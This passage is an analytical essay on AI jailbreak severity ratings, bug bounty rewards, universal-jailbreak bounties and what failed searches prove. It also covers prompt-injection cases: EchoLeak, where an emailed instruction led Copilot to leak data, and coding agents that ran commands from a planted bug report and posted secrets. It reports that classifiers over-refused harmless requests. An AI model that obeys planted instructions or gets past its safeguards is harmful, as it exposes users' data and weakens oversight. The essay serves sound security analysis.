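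The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | No improvement on existing tools |
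| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | The method carries over to many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack | The model does most of the work | The user needs a lot of skill with LLMs |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | It is public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

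Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using LLMs. For example, a jailbreak could take an LLM expert days of careful prompting but produce an attack that a professional hacker could not have written. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

Unreliable output greatly lowers the capability gain if only an expert can pick out the answers that work, because the attacker then has to supply the judgement he wanted from the model. An attacker who can test each answer by running it loses little from the failures. Taking this difference into account gives a better assessment of the 5% jailbreak than CVSS does.

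The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which others may later raise but not lower. Anthropic lists some reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. It may take a long time to fix, or it may become much worse in combination with other open findings.

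People usually calculate risk by multiplying harm by likelihood. Adding the scores does the same thing if each point stands for a fixed multiple, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Anthropic describes the final levels in roughly this way. But if the points on each axis are closer to ordinary rankings, a well-known, easy jailbreak with a small capability gain could get the same total as a secret one that gives experts a powerful new attack.

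### The moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating can change over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe because it gave attackers something new. Getting the same answer from a jailbroken model today rates CJS-0, because the vulnerability is public and every scanner detects it. Log4Shell's own CVSS base score is still 10, since it can do the same damage to an unpatched server as before.

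The main argument for a moving baseline is that a rating should help people decide how urgently to respond. A developer that treated the rediscovery of a famous vulnerability as an emergency would waste its engineers' time and probably tighten its classifiers, which would block people trying to secure their own systems. With a fixed baseline, ratings would also rise as models improved, until almost any jailbreak of a new model was rated critical. Anthropic uses the same moving baseline to decide what its classifiers should block. It aims to prevent Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, but would prefer to allow the rest because defenders need to find them too.

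One objection is that the assessor has to know what attackers already have, and can easily check public scanners but not a criminal gang's private tools. The baseline also includes other companies' models, which could make severity ratings too low. Suppose three developers release models that are equally good at hacking, and someone jailbreaks all three. If the baseline includes what the other models do when jailbroken, each developer could rate its own jailbreak zero because the other two offer the same help. No developer would then have a serious finding to fix, even though attackers would have gained a lot.

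The emphasis on experts may also be misplaced. Many neglected computers still have old vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak that helps thousands of beginners exploit them might do more harm than one that helps a few professionals. Under the draft, an assessor who found that such a jailbreak offered nothing beyond existing tools would stop before considering how easy it was to use.

A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense for judging immediate danger, but it also lets a developer lower a jailbreak's severity rating by getting the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The score would have to go up as soon as the method leaked or someone less discreet found it.

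Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the scale that others may use to judge its models. A low rating could help a developer argue that a jailbroken model should stay on sale. The rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but it does not help with capability gain, where a single judgement can end the assessment at zero. Anthropic asked for criticism of the draft and said that industry partners and the government had given it feedback. An outside assessor would be a better safeguard, just as NIST could score the Log4Shell vulnerability with no stake in Log4j.

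The second proposal came in November 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has four similar axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and also uses a moving baseline. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if they could buy an equally good attack on the black market. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless, and that companies should deal with it under their ordinary policies.

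In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This should prevent a trivial jailbreak from earning a high rating because it is easy to find and use. More companies support this framework than Anthropic's draft, but the Forum's founding members are developers whose own products it would rate. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and has advised against relying on it before then.

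Mozilla's bounty programme for AI models, 0DIN, avoids the baseline problem by using a fixed test. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the programme rates the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 10 and checks the model's answers on set subjects for the technical content that a harmful answer would contain. An answer that scores at least 70% qualifies for submission. Researchers can run the test themselves and know whether they have passed before writing a report, which neither of the developers' scales allows. However, an answer can contain all the expected details and still be wrong, or be no more useful than a library book.

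### How severity becomes a payment

A reward table usually gives a range for each severity level, and some companies add bonuses. OpenAI revised the table for its security bounty on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000.

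Three bonuses can then increase the base reward. The first is for a high-quality report that reliably demonstrates the flaw, which also discourages unverified claims. The second is for loyalty and has five tiers. The third is for taking part in short campaigns, mostly on newly launched features. OpenAI had already tried limited-time bonuses in March 2025.

OpenAI's example of the highest possible reward starts from the $100,000 base. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for report quality, which together make $149,500. It puts the total at $171,925 for a researcher in the top loyalty tier but does not give the loyalty factor. Dividing the total by $149,500 gives 1.15, so the full calculation appears to be:

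$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same factor fits a second example. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. A $30,000 base with the same three bonuses comes to $51,577.50. Both totals are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made.

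The bonuses together add at most 72%, and few people will qualify for all three. A newcomer who wrote an excellent report on the same account takeover, outside any campaign, would earn up to $34,500. That is still more than five times the old figure, so most of the increase comes from the higher base.

The severity level affects a researcher's income far more than the bonuses do. Punto Informatico reports that the firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, yet the site's example of an exceptional flaw, which could earn $100,000, also lets an attacker read users' messages. A twentyfold gap between two flaws that sound alike makes it very hard to predict what a finding will earn, though there may be a good reason for the gap, such as how hard the attack was to carry out.

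OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. It calculates this top-up from the base and loyalty amounts only. Without an arrangement like this, researchers would learn to hold back reports whenever they expected rewards to rise.

Google's AI programme bases rewards more on which product has the flaw and what the flaw does. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, a flaw in Google Search earns more than a similar one in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. The highest rewards, up to $20,000, go to flaws that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak sensitive data.

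A severe flaw can earn little or no reward, because a reward reflects what the information is worth to the company. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak is more severe if it is widely known. Both rules are sensible, because a public jailbreak puts more people at risk but another report of it gives the company no new information.

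### Payment per flaw and prizes

Most bounties pay for every new flaw, whereas a prize pays whoever reaches a difficult goal, or sometimes only the first person to reach it. Developers tend to use prizes for universal jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological questions to $50,000, and it may give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. The increase also covered the older GPT-5.5 model, although OpenAI ended testing on that model 18 days later. Anthropic's maximum reward for a new universal jailbreak has risen from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in its current programme, according to the essay.

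A researcher choosing between the two would want to know her expected hourly earnings from each. In the table below, she spends 100 hours on each. The rewards are OpenAI's, but the chances of success, the numbers of entrants and the rule that only the first success counts are invented for the example.

| How she spends 100 hours | Assumed result | Expected return per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety flaws at $250 each | Three paid reports | $7.50 |
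| A critical security flaw at $30,000 | 10% chance of finding one | $30.00 |
| A $50,000 prize for every success | 2% chance of success | $10.00 |
| A $50,000 prize for the first success, 50 entrants | 2% chance each | $6.36 |
| A $50,000 prize for the first success, 200 entrants | 2% chance each | $2.46 |

In the fourth row, the chance that at least one of the 50 entrants succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so the company can expect to pay about $31,800. If all the entrants are equally good, each can expect a fiftieth of that, or $636, for 100 hours of work. With 200 entrants, someone is almost certain to win, but each person's expected share is much smaller.

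This arrangement favours the company, which gets 5,000 hours of skilled work for at most $50,000, while at least 98% of the entrants earn nothing. Someone who could earn $60 an hour elsewhere would need a 12% chance of winning to make the time worthwhile, even if nobody else entered. To attract such people, a company can limit the number of entrants, pay for partial success or raise the prize.

Paying only the first winner gives everyone else a reason to stop looking once someone succeeds. The company may then learn of one method when several exist. Paying for every success keeps people searching but also encourages them to submit small variations on a known jailbreak, which makes the problem of duplicates worse.

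### Are the rewards too low?

The essay mainly criticises OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. When the author checked, the programme had rewarded six flaws in total, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. That is also the minimum, so every reward in those months must have been at or very near that amount. The maximum is $7,500, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

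The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. Alternatively, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish what it has accepted and rejected.

Six rewards may also be less surprising given how recently the programme had become public. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI did not announce it publicly until 25 March 2026. The essay also gives the biological prize as $25,000, so it seems to have been written before the prize increased on 9 July. If so, the programme had been public for at most 15 weeks, which gave researchers little time to learn the new rules and get reports through triage.

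The small number of rewards could reflect few flaws, little searching or narrow rules. At $7.50 an hour, most skilled researchers would soon move to other work, and a programme that excludes jailbreaks will never count them, however many exist. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the ones it did. If most of the rejected reports were jailbreaks or rude answers, the case that the systems are robust would be stronger. If many were real hijackings of agents that worked only a third of the time, the small number of rewards would mostly reflect the 50% rule. The essay recommends that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports along with the amounts paid, which would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

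OpenAI's November revision lends some support to the complaint about pay. Punto Informatico describes the company's earlier security rewards as rather low compared with its competitors', and OpenAI probably wouldn't have quadrupled them if it had been satisfied with the reports it was getting. Companies have some room to pay more, since earlier research cited by Piao and colleagues found that bounties often cost less than internal security work.

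The revision applied to the security bounty, however, so it widened the gap between the two programmes. A well-documented critical vulnerability in ChatGPT can now earn a newcomer $34,500, more than four times the reported maximum for a safety flaw. Researchers who can find both kinds have a strong financial reason to focus on conventional vulnerabilities, so OpenAI would probably receive few good safety reports even if its agents had many safety flaws.

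## Bounties for universal jailbreaks and what a failed search proves

Anthropic has reported several times that outsiders searched for a universal jailbreak and failed to find one. How much such a report proves depends on what the company would have counted as a success, and on how long and how well people searched.

### What counts as universal

Anthropic opened its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Under the rules in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a jailbreak is universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the number matters because someone without scientific training would need good answers to many questions to make a weapon, since they could not spot a wrong answer or fill the gaps themselves.

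The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker needs detailed answers at all ten steps of a process. With a 60% chance of getting one at each step, he would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and the argument is much weaker for attacks that need only a little advice. Anthropic concedes the last point in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), describing its protection against such attacks as lower.

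Each programme sets its own criteria for a successful jailbreak. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a single prompt had to get the model to answer ten questions, starting from a new chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five and kept the other conditions.

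To see how much the pass mark matters, suppose a method has an independent 80% chance of getting a usable answer to each question. The last column gives its chance of getting usable answers to the whole set in one attempt.

| Programme | Questions | What passes | Chance for the 80% method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype test (2024) | 10 | One method, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's | 11% |
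| Anthropic, public demo (February 2025) | 8 | One method, with little change between questions | 17% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 10 | One prompt from a clean chat | 11% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (September 2025) | 10 | One prompt from a clean chat, without setting off moderation | 11% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 5 | One prompt from a clean chat, without setting off moderation | 33% |

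Testers who can try again will succeed more often than this. But on each attempt, the same method is three times as likely to pass with five questions as with ten, so a company could get more or fewer "universal" jailbreaks by changing the number of questions, without changing its model.

### Anthropic's prototype test and public demo

For the prototype test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. Over two months, they attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by early classifiers, using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the test.

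The testers submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Some of these probably scored higher than their usefulness justified, because the automatic grader could award points to a long, rambling answer.

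The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. No search would find a jailbreak in a system that refused everything, so a developer should always report the refusal rate alongside the search result. Anthropic later built classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 183 testers had not attacked those classifiers.

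One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let the model continue briefly after a classifier had flagged its answer. They left it out of the results because the classifier itself had worked, though an attacker would still have got the answers. In its safeguards report a few months later, Anthropic said it would treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, this jailbreak would count against the prototype.

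From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The safeguards report describes the 339 as people who got past the first question, so more people probably tried.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply part of one answer. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000. The demo produced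 one, two or four successes, depending on whether the borderline case and the sets of separate jailbreaks count.

### The May 2025 programme and later classifiers

Anthropic's invite-only programme of May 2025 tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic gave no results when it closed the programme. Its safeguards report, also published in May, says its bounty and other red-teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that the company had a remedy for each. Most of these jailbreaks produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model would.

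*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results, comparing four systems using eight questions. The earlier-generation system checks a user's messages and the model's answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question. The two-stage system uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious conversations for a better one to check. The production system replaces that first classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

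| System | Testers' queries | Attacks that answered six or more questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier generation guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the May programme, so its figures probably include that programme's results. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets answers to all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions. By that definition, the single attack in the bottom row could count as universal.

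The production system is more practical. Anthropic says the system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and adds about 1% extra computation. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than the table suggests, because testers sent it far fewer queries. If it had been exactly as weak as the earlier generation, 198,000 queries would have produced, on average, about 3.7 attacks that got answers to six or more questions. Testers would still have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time, and would have found no attack that got answers to all eight about 32% of the time.

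For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The sample questions and higher rewards should have helped testers find universal jailbreaks, so their failure to find any is somewhat more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

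OpenAI opened its first bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological and chemical questions in July 2025, soon after it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It offered the same rewards for GPT-5, with testing from 16 September. The GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 dropped the prize for using several prompts and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In the private programme that followed in July, OpenAI doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6.

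None of these announcements indicates whether anyone won. The non-disclosure agreement for the first three bounties covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Outsiders can't infer much from the higher reward either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded, because too few good researchers had applied, or because someone had succeeded and the company wanted more such reports.

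OpenAI could publish the number of testers, their hours and the number of passes, as Anthropic did after its demo, without revealing its questions or anyone's methods. Until it does, these bounties may help OpenAI's engineers but give everyone else almost no evidence about the safety of its models.

### How much a search without a find rules out

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which finding nothing would happen only 5% of the time:

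e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*T*

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success in the prototype test give a 95% upper bound of one success per 1,000 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. If the true rate were at that upper bound, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak in that time.

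The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, because Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that testers reported. Using the central estimate, the bound falls to about one success per 1,600 hours. But they warn that testers may have overstated their hours.

The true rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero. But a rate not far below the bound is realistic, because the demo's participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the demo, testers would still have had a 44% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance in 4,720 hours. The two systems could therefore easily have been equally strong, even though testers found a universal jailbreak only in the demo.

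The bound falls only in proportion to the hours searched, so tightening it takes much more effort. To rule out a rate of one success per 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours without a success, about eight times the effort that went into the demo.

### Skill, changing systems and real attackers

The calculation treats every tester's hours as equally productive, and the demo shows how wrong this can be. According to the safeguards report, each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. Together they spent about 200 of the 3,700 hours, or 5%. Dividing all 3,700 hours by four successes gives one success per 925 hours, more than 18 times the winners' average. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the winners' average leaves out equally skilled people who ran out of time.

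If only 5% of the prototype's 3,000 hours came from people as skilled as the demo's winners, those people searched for 150 hours. Finding no universal jailbreak in that time rules out only success rates above one per 50 hours, so a skilled attacker could still need little more than a working week to find one.

The rate is not constant for one person either, because testers build on what they have learned. The 183 people in the prototype test spent an average of 16 hours each if the total was 3,000, or 26 if it was 4,720. Both averages are below the 33 hours that the fastest demo winner needed. Some people surely stayed much longer than average, but the total also includes many hours from people who gave up early, and those hours contribute very little to the search. Companies could account for this by publishing how many testers passed 30, 50 or 100 hours.

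The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. In the safeguards report, Anthropic warns that its live classifiers might be easier to break than the ones in the demo, because they were smaller and were meant to refuse fewer harmless requests. It also expects testers to adapt as they get used to classifiers.

Changes can also help the defender. Anthropic says it can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, although deploying it may take days. In one experiment, engineers retrained a classifier on variations of the attacks in the first half of a set of testing data. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

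Anthropic can fix universal jailbreaks quickly, so its main safety argument does not depend on their being impossible to find. The company expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This claim is much more modest than a headline about thousands of hours without a success, and more useful, because outsiders could check it by tracking how long public jailbreaks keep working. It does not cover jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, which Anthropic considers less likely.

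Finally, testers have some advantages over real attackers. The demo gave participants an automatic grader, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback to pass the sixth question. A real attacker without expertise would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they were right. Repeated attempts might also expose the attacker, since Anthropic can investigate accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers.

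In other ways, a test makes the system look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues paid testers as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to look for a better method. People who sell jailbreaks to criminals or dislike a bounty's rules do not take part. Real attackers may also have better tools than the testers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Bounty testers had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one.

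The footnote is the clearest evidence of what a failed search can miss. The bounty still has some value, because the same programme had found universal jailbreaks in two other systems, which shows that its testers could find such jailbreaks when they were easier to find.

### Claude Fable 5 and three different findings

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request about subjects such as hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

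Before the release, Anthropic ran a bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. ITPro quotes the company as saying that external red-teaming organisations then failed to find one too. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's larger figure of thousands of hours, which covers testing by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups.

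The bounty alone rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours, by the rule of three. At that rate, a thousand members of the public who each spent an hour attacking Fable 5 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a popular model could attract that much effort on its first evening.

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers.

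Many people would call getting past a model's refusals a jailbreak, so the hacker and Anthropic were partly arguing about what the word means. Neither offered good evidence on whether the method was universal. The hacker chose the subjects, and nobody independent graded the answers against a fixed set of questions. Anthropic also said its review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting dangerous content past its safeguards, but outsiders could not check the records.

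Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found the way past Fable 5's safeguards that led to the model being taken offline. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary.

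On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

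Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets some of these requests past the classifiers but does not unlock the dangerous behaviour they are meant to prevent.

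To support this, Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little new. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might also have worked on harder targets. To rule that out, Anthropic would need another search, which would have the same limits as a bounty.

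By imposing controls, the government in effect treated the bypass as too serious to leave to Anthropic's usual repairs. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the order, which the government issued because of a bypass of the old safeguards. Senator Warner questioned whether the government was acting on objective security concerns and, according to CyberScoop, pointed to its hostility towards Anthropic.

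Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, examined Amazon's finding and joined dozens of other security experts in an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reports that she agreed the bypass was easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Her argument does not depend on Anthropic's safeguards being strong, because losing a good tool hurts defenders even if attackers can misuse it.

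None of this contradicts the bounty's result, because Amazon's researchers had not shown that their method worked across many kinds of harmful request. If a bounty tester had found the method before the release, Anthropic could still have announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The announcement was accurate, but it did not address the government's concern, which was whether anyone could get Fable 5 to help with hacking at all.

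Access returned on 1 July, in what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce. The new classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. However, Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help the attacker.

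The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was worth it.

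Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its HackerOne programme for Fable 5 invites reports of potential cyber jailbreaks, whether or not they are universal. This should bring in findings like Amazon's, which a search for universal jailbreaks can easily miss, and let researchers report them to Anthropic before they reach a government minister.

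## What outside researchers have found in LLM products and agents

OpenAI's security bounty paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The total does not separate flaws in the website from flaws that involve the model, but most were probably ordinary software bugs, because the programme's rules excluded the content of the model's answers when it opened.

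Published totals are hard to compare. In its first year of generative AI rewards, Google counted more than 140 reports, most of which led to no change in a product, while OpenAI counts only the flaws it paid for. Neither total reflects severity, since a bug that exposes every user's conversations counts the same as one that exposes a single email address.

### Where the faults lie

Ordinary software bugs occur in the website, app or account system around the model. A typical one lets one customer read another's chats. OpenAI wants people to report bugs that allow unauthorized access to data or features through its security bounty rather than its newer safety bounty.

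The harm from prompt injection depends both on whether the model follows the planted instructions and on what the application then lets it do.

Other flaws are in model files and in the software that developers use to load and run models. Some model files can contain program code as well as the numbers that make up the model, so a developer who opens a stranger's file may run the stranger's program. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, has a setting that should prevent this. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), an anonymous digest, lists a flaw that bypassed the setting and scored 9.3 on CVSS. It also lists a critical flaw in vLLM, a program for running models on servers, that let attackers take over a machine with a malicious video link. Both flaws are in the supporting software rather than the models, and a flaw in one library can expose every company that uses it.

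### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that they could steal a company's data through the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot answers an employee's questions by first searching her mail and documents for relevant text. An attacker could send her an email containing instructions for Copilot. When she later asked about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions and send some of the material to the attacker.

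The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and described it as a zero-click vulnerability because the user did not have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it exposed anything in Copilot's context, meaning all the text the model was working with at the time. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack chained several bypasses to get past Microsoft's existing defences, including a classifier for planted instructions and a filter on links.

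The repair took nearly five months, which Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* explains some of the delay. Microsoft first tried to block the paths the attack used in each affected application, but this failed, partly because the model behaved unpredictably. The company reportedly had a patch ready by April but held it back when engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. It finished the repair that month and applied it to customers' systems automatically. The researchers published their findings on 11 June.

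Microsoft says nobody used the flaw to reach customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders cannot check this against Microsoft's records, but it is plausible because the researchers kept the method private until the flaw was fixed.

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, described it as an extended variant of an attack that people had already found in a dozen products. In that attack, the model puts private data into the address of a link, and the user's click sends the data to the attacker. Both descriptions can be right, because EchoLeak was a version of this attack that needed no click, which made it much more dangerous.

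Willison also gives a test for spotting such flaws in advance. A system is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model still obeys planted instructions. For an email assistant, the easiest to remove is usually the ability to send data out, since the assistant must read both private mail and messages from strangers to do its job.

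### Coding agents that leaked secrets

Many software projects let an agent automatically read and reply to proposed code changes. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so the agent reads text from strangers, and it often runs on a machine that holds the project's secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own projects, using default settings. A proposal came with what looked like a tidy bug report. The agent took commands from the report, had them approved and posted the output where the sender could read it. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets this way.

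Meged says prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and he places the actual vulnerabilities in the harness, the software that turns a model's output into commands and controls which ones are allowed. One check approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the output by default. Neither step was wrong by itself. The case therefore falls between prompt injection and an ordinary software bug, and a model slightly better at resisting planted instructions would not have removed the weakness.

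Meged reported a flaw to Anthropic, which fixed it, and he then found another way through. This happened several times, and Anthropic paid him for each round. He could see from each patch what the company now treated as safe or unsafe, and he used that to decide where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets by a route that none of the earlier fixes blocked and that left nothing in the logs. Meged does not think the repairs were careless, since each one closed the hole it was meant to close.

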